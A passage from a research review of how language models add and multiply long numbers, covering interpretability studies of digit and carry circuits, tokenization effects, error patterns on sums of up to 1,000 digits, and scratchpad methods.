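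Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the account in GPT-J by replacing the model's internal representation of the first operand with the one from another sum. Replacing only the part that fitted the helix shifted the answer about 86 per cent as much as replacing all of it. Just 1 per cent of the neurons were enough to solve 80 per cent of the problems, and the model kept about three-quarters of that performance when these neurons' inputs were replaced with values calculated from the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two operands' angles, and they acknowledge that the method they describe may be only one of several that the models use together.

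GPT-J also seemed to represent numbers of 100 and above differently from smaller ones, with a sharp break at 100 in the part of the representation that tracks size. The break appeared even among numbers that are all single tokens. The study's sums used only operands below 100, and the researchers fitted their helix to that range.

The account fits a newer model, Google's Gemma 4 12B, less well. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied this model, which writes one digit at a time, on problems with answers up to 99. They found a small set of internal directions that controlled the answer. The directions most like circles accounted for only 23 per cent of the effect, compared with 84 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. So circles may be a common way to represent numbers without being how every model adds them.

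### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The main study to look inside a commercial model is Anthropic's. In 2025, its researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model in the Claude family, and one of their examples was 36 + 59. They used a method from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, which trains a more interpretable substitute to imitate the model's neurons, then traces which parts of the substitute influence which others on a given prompt.

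"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two paths that work at the same time when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One uses the rough sizes of the operands to estimate that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and works like a lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

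This method gets the carry right without a separate carrying step. The units digits of 36 and 59 add up to 15, so the tens digit of the answer has to be 9 rather than 8. The estimate already determines this, and it only has to be accurate to within about 5, because any ten consecutive numbers include just one that ends in 5.

The same two paths would not be enough to add long numbers, because estimating a 15-digit answer to within 5 would need a relative precision of a few parts in a quadrillion. A model could instead use a chain of such paths, one for each group of digits, but the two-digit example does not show whether Haiku does this.

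Anthropic's blog post about the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, adds that Claude described the school method of carrying the 1 when asked how it had solved the sum. Claude presumably learned this explanation from text written by people. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence about what its weights do.

### A separate circuit for each digit

Llama 3 writes 578 as one token, so it has to work out all three digits at once. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model works out each digit separately. Using three-digit sums with no carries, they looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column, then copied those neurons' values from one sum into another.

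For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying only the units neurons from the second sum into the first should turn 578 into 573, and it often did. The table shows how often the copying changed the targeted digit and nothing else.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

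Even when the copying did not change the answer, it usually raised the probability of the expected one. The circuits had less control over the larger Llama model. This could mean that a bigger model spreads the calculation more widely, or only that the researchers found less of the relevant circuit.

These results may be compatible with those of Nikankin and colleagues. A neuron that responds to answers between 900 and 999 also responds to a hundreds digit of 9, and one that responds to even answers depends on the units digit. Baeumel and colleagues found examples of both in the expected circuits, though they describe this comparison as small and exploratory. The circles also overlap with the heuristics, since a neuron for even numbers is part of the circle with two steps. All three accounts may well be partial descriptions of the same neurons.

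Llama 3 8B's digit circuits use largely different neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, whereas a person using the school method applies the same table of single-digit sums in every column. A model that learns 4 + 3 in one column therefore does not automatically learn it in the next. This may help explain why the models that Hu and colleagues fine-tuned could not add 5 + 5 in the tens column after practising it only in the units column.

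### What happens to the carry

The digit circuits don't seem to handle carrying. Baeumel and colleagues copied the activations of the units-digit neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the copied activations changed the units digit mostly without adding a carry to the tens digit. Some other part of the model must supply the carry, and the study did not identify it.

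An earlier study by the same group, *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which write one digit at a time and so produce the hundreds digit first. At that point, a probe could read the tens digit of the answer fairly well, but its accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24 per cent, where guessing would give about 10. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that the models use only the next column to predict a carry, and guess at random if its digits add up to 9. Both models did much worse on sums chosen so that the tens digits add up to 9 than on other sums.

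By one calculation, a method that ignores the units column would get the hundreds digit right 97.4 per cent of the time, close to the measured scores of 94.6 to 98.0 per cent. But the calculation treats all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. A total of 9 in the tens column, where the carry depends on the units, comes up one time in ten, so the method should score about 95 per cent. Gemma scored 97.1 per cent without an example and 98.0 with one. Even if all its mistakes came from these ambiguous cases, it must have got at least 70 per cent of them right. It probably has some information about the units column, though not enough to use reliably.

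Juan and colleagues found that Gemma 4 had already worked out the second digit of a two-digit answer while writing the first. In pairs of numbers with the same first digit, changing the stored number left the first digit unchanged but changed the second as intended in 77.6 per cent of cases. This is clear evidence of computing ahead, but two-digit answers have only one digit after the first, so the results don't show whether newer models compute further ahead.

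In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer numbers. They gave Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, 10,000 problems that each added three 10-digit numbers, and examined its internal values as it wrote each digit. The values formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model could write. Within each cluster, the values were arranged by the incoming carry, which can be 0, 1 or 2 when adding three numbers.

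The carry seemed to vary continuously. Wen and colleagues define a "carry potential" for each column, which adds up the columns to its right with less weight the further away they are. If *r*₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the total in the one after that, and so on, the potential is

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1,000 + …

The correct carry is the potential Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. Φ for the hundreds column is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1.

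Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the potential Φ with some random error and then rounds it. An estimate on the wrong side of a whole number makes the carry wrong by 1, and the model's mistakes were concentrated where Φ is near a whole number. With two operands, Φ is close to 1 when the next column adds up to 9 or 10, and Bie and colleagues found these close carries error-prone. A probe could often recover the right digit even when the model wrote the wrong one, and the researchers used this to correct some mistakes.

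If this account is right, such a method should work quite well on long random numbers. Distant columns contribute very little to Φ, so the chance of an error in any one column should hardly depend on the length of the sum. But the method would fail on a long enough chain of columns in which the digits sum to nine. For the first column of 44,444 + 55,555, Φ is 0.9999 and there is no carry. For 44,445 + 55,555, Φ is exactly 1 and there is a carry. Each extra column in the chain makes this difference ten times smaller, so it eventually becomes smaller than any fixed amount of error.

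A model like this would have learned something that applies beyond its training lengths, but not the full rule. It could even pass the forum commenter's test with random 15-digit sums. The evidence so far comes from one fairly small model, and the researchers assumed that the model generally added the digits within each column correctly.

### Other notations and other lengths

A general rule for addition should work however a sum is written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared how three Llama 3 models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, handled plain sums, word problems and Python code using numbers below 1,000. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats, and these neurons mostly responded to the same kinds of pattern in each.

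Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' values from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. The researchers conclude that the formats share one circuit, which sometimes ends up in the wrong state.

The experiment gives firmer evidence that the model reads out answers in the same way in every format than that it calculates them in the same way. The copied values came from late layers of a run in which the model had already computed the answer, so they may have carried the answer itself. The numbers were also written the same way in all three formats. Comma-separated digits, on which Codex failed, would be a harder test because they change how the operands reach the model.

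Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, gave Google's Gemma-2-2b sums with every combination of operand lengths from one to eight digits, after two solved examples of the same kind. For each combination, they measured how much each attention head contributed to the right answer.

In the paper's detailed results, the circuit the model used for addition depended mainly on whether one number was longer than the other. The combinations fell into three groups: operands of equal length, sums with a single-digit operand, and all other unequal lengths. Within the equal-length group, the circuits were broadly similar, apart from those for one-digit sums. That group includes both four-digit and eight-digit addition, so the results conflict with the paper's summary, which says the model uses substantially different methods for the two.

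This would make sense if the heads mainly line up the digits. When the operands have different lengths, the matching digits are in different positions, so the model has to retrieve them differently. Sun and colleagues measured only attention heads because they assumed that neurons mainly store facts. The other studies found that neurons do most of the arithmetic, so the circuit change may reflect a difference in how the model finds the digits rather than how it adds them. Accuracy still fell as equal-length numbers grew longer, although the circuits were similar.

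### From a mechanism to a scaling view

Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and concluded that the models have no robust algorithm for arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied both models and concluded that they had learned a mathematical algorithm. The two groups disagree partly about what "algorithm" means. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, had already objected to using the word for the method Nanda and colleagues' network learned, because it is a numerical approximation that works for only one modulus. For the scaling dispute, whether a method still works on longer numbers matters more than whether it is called an algorithm.

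A bag of heuristics does not establish the weak view, because it could be part of a general method for addition. The school method also relies on a memorized table, the hundred sums of two single digits. Llama 3 splits a 15-digit number into five three-digit tokens, so its heuristics for three-digit sums could serve as a similar table. With enough neurons, those heuristics could cover all one million pairs of numbers below 1,000, but to add 15-digit numbers the model would also have to match up the tokens and pass carries between them.

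A clean circuit for three-digit numbers is also not much evidence for the strong view. Even with a perfect circuit, the model could fail on six-digit numbers if it fetched the wrong tokens or lost the carry between them. Carries between three-digit groups would be fairly easy to get right on random sums, because a group's carry depends on the group after it only when its two numbers add up to exactly 999, which happens one time in a thousand. Matching up the groups may therefore be the harder part, and studies in which every number is a single token can't test it.

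The circuits that Rivadeneira Quintero's agent wrote into Qwen2.5 have parts that match up digits and parts that check for carries, and these are the parts to look for in trained models. Of the studies of trained models, only those on Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2b used numbers long enough for such parts to matter much, and neither study removed any number lengths from the training data.

The evidence on scale is even more limited. Most of the models studied have between 1 and 20 billion parameters, and the largest has 70 billion, less than half as many as GPT-3. Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in Llama 3 8B and 70B, even though the second is almost nine times larger. But they tested only single-token numbers, which both models already added almost perfectly, so a different method could hardly have improved the larger model's accuracy. It would be more informative to look for the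 parts that match up digits and pass on carries in models of several sizes trained on the same text, such as the Pythia family.

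## How later models do on longer numbers and unfamiliar notation

Outsiders can't examine the weights of most commercial models, but anyone can give them long sums and see which digits are wrong. A model that lines up digits badly makes different mistakes from one that loses carries. The way accuracy falls as the numbers grow is also evidence of what a model has learned, though weaker than it first appears.

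### Three curves

Imagine three models. One only interpolates, and its training data covers sums of up to 20 digits. Another follows the rule for addition but gets 2 per cent of close carries wrong. The last follows the rule without mistakes. About one column in five of a random sum is a close carry, so the table gives these percentages of correct answers:

| Digits | Close carries, on average | Interpolates up to 20 digits | Rule with 2% slips | Reliable rule |
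|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| 15 | 3 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 82 | 100 |
| 75 | 15 | 0 | 74 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 67 | 100 |

As numbers get longer, interpolation leads to an abrupt drop in accuracy. Slips lead to a geometric decline, in which each extra close carry multiplies accuracy by the same 0.98, while a reliable rule keeps accuracy constant. In Rivadeneira Quintero's experiments, fine-tuning led to something close to an abrupt drop, while circuits written by an AI agent kept accuracy constant up to 30 digits.

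It is harder to tell which view fits commercial models. Long sums probably become rarer only gradually in their training data, which would make accuracy decline gradually as numbers get longer instead of dropping suddenly.

### GPT-4 and the place of the commas

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replaced GPT-3's irregular number tokens with groups of three digits, counted from the left, whereas commas group digits from the right. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the tokenizer splits the operands into 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, and the answer into 118, 315, 36. The answer's tokens therefore cover different columns from the operands' tokens.

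*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) measured how much this mattered. The March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given 90 random sums of 7- to 9-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt. Singh and Strouse then added commas to the numbers, as in 8,302,080. A comma is always a separate token, so this forces the model to group the digits from the right. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent, and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent.

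Singh and Strouse found that other separators, as in 8#302#080, worked about as well as commas with GPT-3.5, so the benefit of commas probably does not come from their familiarity in ordinary text. Adding spaces around the plus and equals signs did not help, which suggests that the benefit does not come from extra tokens giving the model more room to calculate either. Separators that kept the grouping from the left, as in 830,208,0, often lowered accuracy, and the model sometimes "corrected" such numbers by adding zeros at the end.

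GPT-3.5 was thus less tied to familiar formats than Codex, which failed when commas separated every digit. But each group of three digits was still a common token, and GPT-3.5 had eight examples of the new format instead of three.

On a larger set of sums in the usual notation, GPT-3.5 did well when the answer was no longer than the longer operand, but its accuracy dropped to 8.25 per cent when a final carry made the answer one digit longer, as in the example above. In nearly all these failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The way the answer is split into tokens may explain this. In the example, the first groups, 830 and 352, plus a carry from the groups after them, make 1,183. The first token of the answer is 118, so the 3 has to start the next token, together with digits from a different pair of groups.

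Singh and Strouse think such a regular error strongly suggests an underlying algorithm, because a model that matched sums loosely to similar ones should make more varied mistakes. They also found that accuracy hardly depended on how many carries a sum needed. But a regular error shows only that the model has some fixed procedure, and Marcus's network made regular errors too.

The comma results show that much of the failure on plain numbers came from how their digits were split into tokens. When digits were grouped from the right, GPT-3.5 got only 25 of 1,300 sums wrong, and 24 of those answers were off by one in some digit, nearly always the last digit of a token. The remaining difficulty was mostly in carrying from one group to the next.

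### Sums of up to 100 digits

Bie and colleagues tested newer models on much longer numbers. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 random sums of two numbers of that length and sent each sum to seven systems: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the open model Gemma 3 27B, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They counted a reply as correct if any number in it was the right answer.

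Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent for every system except the one with code. Most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Even the system with code sometimes failed because it either didn't use the code or miscopied the result. Some models did better at certain lengths than at slightly shorter ones.

It is unclear whether the models gave these answers directly. The prompt discourages visible working, but many recent models can also produce hidden reasoning before they reply. Bie and colleagues describe their subjects as "frontier reasoning models" but don't report whether this reasoning was switched on. Unlike the studies of model internals, these scores therefore can't show what the models compute in a single pass.

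Most of the wrong answers fitted one of two patterns. One was misalignment, where the model adds the right digits in the wrong columns. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum produced by a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002 per cent of the time.

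The other pattern was the close-carry error, in which the first wrong digit is off by 1 because of a close carry in the next column. Together, the two patterns account for these shares of each model's errors:

| Model | Errors explained | Digits per token | Most common misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 | 3 places |
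| GPT-5 | 62.9% | 3 | No strong preference for one direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced "runaway" answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct answer and sometimes thousands of digits long. The token sizes for the Claude and Gemini models are inferences from how the companies count tokens.

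The usual size of the shift suggests that several models are off by one whole token. GPT-5 was also noticeably more accurate when the operands' length was a multiple of three, which is consistent with its three-digit tokens, since every token is then full. The mechanism isn't clear, though, because two numbers of equal length split at the same places whether or not the last token is full.

Models that read one digit at a time made more misalignment errors overall because they have three times as many tokens to line up, so short tokens don't solve the problem. Many of the small transformers trained on sums had also failed because of misalignment, and much larger models trained on far more text evidently still made these errors.

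### Random slips or a short window

Bie and colleagues conclude that current models lack a reliable way to add. They also tested whether the slip formula, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, explains the close-carry errors.

They took problems with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits, and chose the slip rate *p* that matched each model's error rate on them. Then they counted how many close carries each model got right before its first mistake. If the slips are independent, the chance of exactly *i* successes before the first mistake is *p*(1 − *p*)^*i*. The results were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models slipped less often than predicted at the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the number.

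A model that fails on long sums may therefore still have an algorithm, but the good fit doesn't show that these models have the full rule. The test excluded problems that a model got wrong for other reasons, so it doesn't explain the misalignments, which were the main problem for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A model with an incomplete rule could also pass the test. Suppose a model uses only the two columns to the right to predict a carry, and guesses when the digits in each column add up to 9. Such pairs of columns occur at random places in random sums, so its mistakes would look like random slips. It would get roughly 94 per cent of 15-digit sums and 70 per cent of 75-digit sums right, almost the same as a model that applies the whole rule but slips on 2 per cent of close carries.

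Sums with long carry chains would tell the two apart, and sums of more than two numbers can also help. Baeumel and colleagues gave sums such as 147 + 245 + 312 + 104 to the models that seemed to look only one column ahead. Accuracy fell, as expected of a systematic limit, because carries in such sums are larger and harder to anticipate.

### Error rates that grow with length

Bie and colleagues' test is also limited because all its problems had 15 close carries. It can show that *p* is roughly constant along a number of about 75 digits, but not that *p* is the same for 20-digit numbers as for 75-digit ones, and other evidence suggests that *p* differs between them.

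Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave five commercial models three kinds of repetitive task, with all tools switched off. The tasks were adding whole numbers, replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. They drew 19 curves of accuracy against length, and a constant, independent error rate failed to fit any of them. Accuracy stayed near 100 per cent for short problems and then fell faster than geometrically. One formula that fitted was

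accuracy = exp(−*β* × *N* × *α*^(*N*−1)),

where *N* is the length, *β* is the error rate per step on the shortest problems, and *α* is the factor by which that rate grows with each extra step. The fitted values of *α* were between 1.003 and 1.10. With *β* = 0.001 and *α* = 1.03, accuracy is 99 per cent at 10 steps and 81 per cent at 50, but only 15 per cent at 100. If the error rate stayed at 0.001, accuracy at 100 steps would still be 90 per cent. Other curves with a similar shape fitted about as well, so the data establish that errors accumulate, but not the exact formula. The models also had to solve ten problems in each reply, which may have made long problems harder than they would be singly.

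In *A model of errors in transformers*, the researchers also found that a constant error rate fitted badly, and they proposed a reason. At each step of a sum, a model needs only a few of the tokens in front of it, but attention never ignores the others completely. The more irrelevant digits there are, the more noise they add, and the model writes a wrong digit once the noise passes a threshold. This gives a formula with two adjustable numbers: *r*, a noise rate, and *q*, roughly the number of wrong answers that compete with the right one. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to

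accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*r* × *c*²)),

where *c* is the length of the problem. With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at 50 digits, 63 per cent at 100 and 22 per cent at 200. The formula described most of the 24 combinations of three models and eight tasks quite well, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition did not fit at all. All three models could reason before answering.

Both studies included tasks whose rule a model almost certainly knows. Moving each letter one place along the alphabet involves no carrying, and a small table covers every case. For the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles in *A model of errors in transformers*, the prompt contained an explicit algorithm for every move. Accuracy still collapsed on long problems. So a steep drop in accuracy doesn't show that a model lacks a general method, even if it looks like the drop expected at the edge of the training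 data.

The strong view as the forum commenter stated it still fails, because a model whose errors multiply as the numbers grow doesn't add long numbers correctly, even if it has the right rule. These results also don't rule out the weak view for addition, since having fewer examples of longer sums would also make accuracy fall faster than geometrically.

### Other bases and symbols

Changing the notation can test whether a model has learned the rule for addition without making the numbers longer. School addition works the same way in any base, except that columns carry at a different total. A model that had learned the general procedure should need to be told little more than the base, whereas one that relied on familiar sums would have far fewer to draw on in an unfamiliar base.

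In *A model of errors in transformers*, all three models were worse at adding binary numbers than decimal numbers with the same number of digits. The binary addition table has only four pairs of digits, so this result could mean that the models rely on familiar sums. It could also arise because binary numbers produce many more close carries. In base 2, a column is a close carry if its total is 1 or 2. About three-quarters of the columns in a random binary sum are close carries, compared with about a fifth in base 10. A model that gets 2 per cent of close carries wrong would get 92 per cent of 20-digit decimal sums right but only 74 per cent of 20-digit binary sums. Base 9 or 11 would be a fairer test, because close carries are about as common there as in base 10.

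Replacing the digits with other symbols avoids this difficulty, since every sum keeps the same carries. According to *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), earlier researchers found that large models good at ordinary addition did poorly with unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A. The second result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that these models had learned a general rule, because the order of the operands doesn't change the sum of any column.

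With unfamiliar symbols, though, the model has to translate each symbol into a digit, add, and translate the answer back. People are slower with new symbols too. A model answering directly has to do all of this in the same number of layers as for ordinary digits. Failure is therefore stronger evidence about direct answers than about what a model could do if it could write out the translation first.

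GPT-3.5's success with numbers like 8#302#080 is a milder case of the same kind. It shows that a model can handle an unfamiliar layout as long as the groups of digits are familiar. Together with the symbol results, it suggests that these models had learned something more general than particular written sums but less general than the method taught in school.

### Multiplication

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues suggested, based on multiplication and similar tasks, that transformers lack the expressive power to calculate functions that combine many smaller steps. The noise formula paper disputes this and attributes the errors to noise. Its three models were asked to multiply 7,869 by increasingly long numbers, and their accuracy fell along the formula's curve. This is only modest support for the noise explanation, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many gradual declines.

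A change to the prompt gives better evidence. The researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn each number into a polynomial, so that 234 becomes 2*x*² + 3*x* + 4, multiply the polynomials, and convert the result back into a number. This labels each digit with its place, much like the index hints that helped small transformers add. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with an ordinary prompt. Flash's weights had not changed, so they could evidently support better multiplication than the ordinary prompt produced.

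Newer models have improved a lot. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal check that uses the same seven products five times each, found no model in May 2025 that could multiply two nine-digit numbers. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Seven products are too few to show much, and the hardest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is such a popular example that its answer may well be in the training data.

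### Results from October 2026

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, ran a more careful comparison on 31 October 2026. It used 20 new random problems at each length, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of up to 20 digits. The commercial and open models in the table all reasoned before answering, and each could write at most 32,768 tokens per problem. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 20.

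| Model | 30-digit sums | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 10-digit products | 20-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 | 19 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3 |
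| Qwen3.5-27B | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Every model in the table except Qwen3.5-27B also got all the 10-digit sums right. The three commercial models' accuracy stayed flat up to 100 digits, as it would if they were applying a reliable rule. Bie and colleagues had found that accuracy declined over this range for every model that didn't use code. The two studies used different prompts and models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from larger models and how much from training them to reason.

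Most of the other failures in the table are weak evidence about arithmetic ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out of tokens on 17 of the 18 thousand-digit sums it missed, and Gemini 4 Argon on 8 of its 11, so both models might have finished these correctly with a higher token limit. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never ran out. Their wrong answers looked like their right ones but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. A single wrong digit suggests a slip, while hundreds suggest that part of a number was misaligned.

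GPT-6.1 Sol made three mistakes in 40 sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Those sums contain about 5,200 close carries, so it made about one mistake per 1,700 close carries. There were too few problems at each length to tell whether its error rate grows with the length of the sum.

Mohsenvand's own system got all 220 problems right, although its model has only 0.8 billion parameters and could not solve any of the 10-digit sums by itself. Mohsenvand trained the model to handle one column at a time. The input is a picture of two digits and an incoming carry, and the output is the total. Addition needs only 242 such pictures, including those with blanks in place of digits, and the model gets every one right. An ordinary computer program lays out the numbers, gives the model each column in turn and writes down the results. Since the model only ever processes these pictures, its accuracy can't fall as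 the numbers grow.

This flat line differs from the one the strong view predicts, because the program lines up the digits and moves from column to column. The result confirms that a tiny model can learn single-column arithmetic perfectly, and that the difficulty in long sums is organizing the columns.

### How the forecasts turned out

Under the weak view, the forum commenter predicted that GPT-4 would only be starting to do well on 5-digit sums and would still often fail to carry across several places. This was too pessimistic. In Singh and Strouse's tests, GPT-4 got 84 per cent of 7- to 9-digit sums right in the usual notation and 99 per cent with commas. The commenter also treated carrying as the main obstacle, whereas the grouping of digits into tokens mattered a great deal for GPT-4. Beating the forecast isn't evidence against the weak view itself, because GPT-4 may have seen many more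 long sums than the commenter expected.

Gwern blamed tokenization for GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic, and the comma results support this. But Gwern's remedy of making each digit a separate token has not been enough for long numbers, judging by the misaligned answers from Gemini and Gemma.

Forecasts based on the number of parameters did worse. *Predictions for GPT-N*, a 2020 forum post, extended the trends across GPT-3's eight sizes and correctly listed arithmetic among the skills that would keep improving, but both scaling views predict that. In another discussion, a reader estimated that perfect five-digit multiplication would take about 400 trillion parameters, assuming that accuracy tripled with each roughly tenfold increase in size. Someone objected that this assumed no advances in design, and the objection proved decisive. In Mohsenvand's comparison, Gemma 4 31B got all 20 of its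 six-digit products right with about 31 billion parameters, about 13,000 times fewer than the estimate. Gemma could reason before answering, which GPT-3 did not do in OpenAI's tests.

The strong forecast was that GPT-5, if not GPT-4, would easily add 15-digit numbers without having seen any sums of 10 or more digits. Bie and colleagues don't list GPT-5's score at 15 digits, but they found that most of their models made errors by 20 digits. By October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol added 100-digit numbers correctly in all 20 attempts, so the part of the forecast about adding 15-digit numbers came true no later than one generation after GPT-5.

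The second half remains untested, because no developer is known to have removed long additions from a model's training data. A short computer program can produce millions of correct 15-digit sums, and a company that wanted better arithmetic would have good reason to train on them. High scores at 15 digits are therefore also consistent with the weak view. Sums of 1,000 digits are much less likely to be common in training data, so the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on them favour the strong view more. But both models could write out their working, which lets a model break a very long sum into short ones of a kind it has seen before.

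## Whether writing out the steps yields a rule that extrapolates

The forum comment's strong forecast allowed GPT-5 "an appropriate prompt", which may cover the written working available to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. But the commenter's reason for the forecast was about predicting text, and web pages that give a sum and its answer usually show no working, so that reason applies to direct answers. A model that succeeds only with written working may have learned something different.

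### One sum, line by line

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write the steps of school addition as text before giving the answer, and called this text a scratchpad. In their layout, 147 + 255 looks like this (the right-hand column is an explanation, which the model doesn't write):

| What the model writes | What it has done |
|---|---|
| 1 4 7 + 2 5 5 , C: 0 | Copied the problem, with no carry yet |
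| 1 4 + 2 5 , 2 C: 1 | 7 + 5 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1 |
| 1 + 2 , 0 2 C: 1 | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1 |
| , 4 0 2 C: 0 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so write 4 and carry nothing |
| 0 4 0 2 | Put the last carry in front |
| 4 0 2 | Given the answer |

To answer directly, the model has to write the 4 first, and the 4 depends on a carry that starts two columns away. With the scratchpad, the model adds 7 and 5 first and writes down the carry. Each new line depends only on the one before it, and each step adds two digits and a carry, which the model has seen many times.

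Nye and colleagues give two further reasons why writing out the steps helps. A longer problem gets more computation, because the model runs again for every token it writes. Writing a definite digit also stops small inaccuracies from building up, which matters most in long carry chains. A model that estimates the carry into the first column of 44,445 + 55,555 has to tell 1 from 0.9999, while a model using a scratchpad only has to read a 1 from the previous line.

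Multiplication can be split up in the same way. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) teaches a model to multiply single digits, add a carry and join digits as separate tasks. To multiply 5,847 by 2, the model starts with 7 × 2 = 14, writes 4 and carries 1, then works out 4 × 2 + 1 = 9, and so on until it reaches 11,694.

The scratchpad layout becomes very long for large numbers because each line copies all the digits not yet used. Adding two *n*-digit numbers takes about 1.5 × *n* × (*n* + 1) digits of working, which is 18 digits for three-digit numbers, 165 for ten-digit numbers and 1.5 million for thousand-digit numbers. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that scratchpads can become hard to use reliably over long sequences.

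GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had at most 32,768 tokens for each thousand-digit sum, or about 33 per column. Even with three digits to a token, the full layout would take some 500,000 tokens, so these models must have used something more compact. Compact working can still store the carry, but the models probably had to find the right digits in the original numbers instead of always taking the last ones left on the line.

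### Early results with scratchpads and detailed prompts

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of one to eight digits, then tested them on sums of nine and ten digits. Models trained without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums. With a scratchpad, accuracy on those sums rose consistently with model size. The strong view predicts this result, although the test sums were at most two digits longer than the longest training sums.

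In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) put the algorithm in the prompt of a Codex model instead of training the model on it. The scratchpad layout worked extremely badly as a prompt, and they thought this was because it left the rule ambiguous. A worked example shows which columns carried but not why. From 182 + 376 alone, a model could conclude that the middle column always carries, which is a small version of the plus and quus problem.

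Their "algorithmic prompt" removed as much of this ambiguity as they could. It explained each step in words and wrote out the calculation behind every digit and carry. It also copied the unused digits to each new step, so that Codex could always take the last one instead of counting to a particular position.

The prompt contained three worked sums with answers of up to five digits. Codex got 90.5 per cent right on sums with 19-digit answers, the longest that reliably fitted into its context, compared with 9.5 per cent when the prompt gave only questions and answers. If every column was equally error-prone, 90.5 per cent accuracy means about one mistake in 190 columns. The same approach raised accuracy on 14-digit subtraction from 16.7 to 65.6 per cent.

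Zhou and colleagues also checked whether Codex was following the steps. Whenever the final answer was right, all the steps were right. When they put a wrong digit into every calculation in the prompt's examples, accuracy fell to nearly zero, but errors in only a few of the steps reduced it only slightly.

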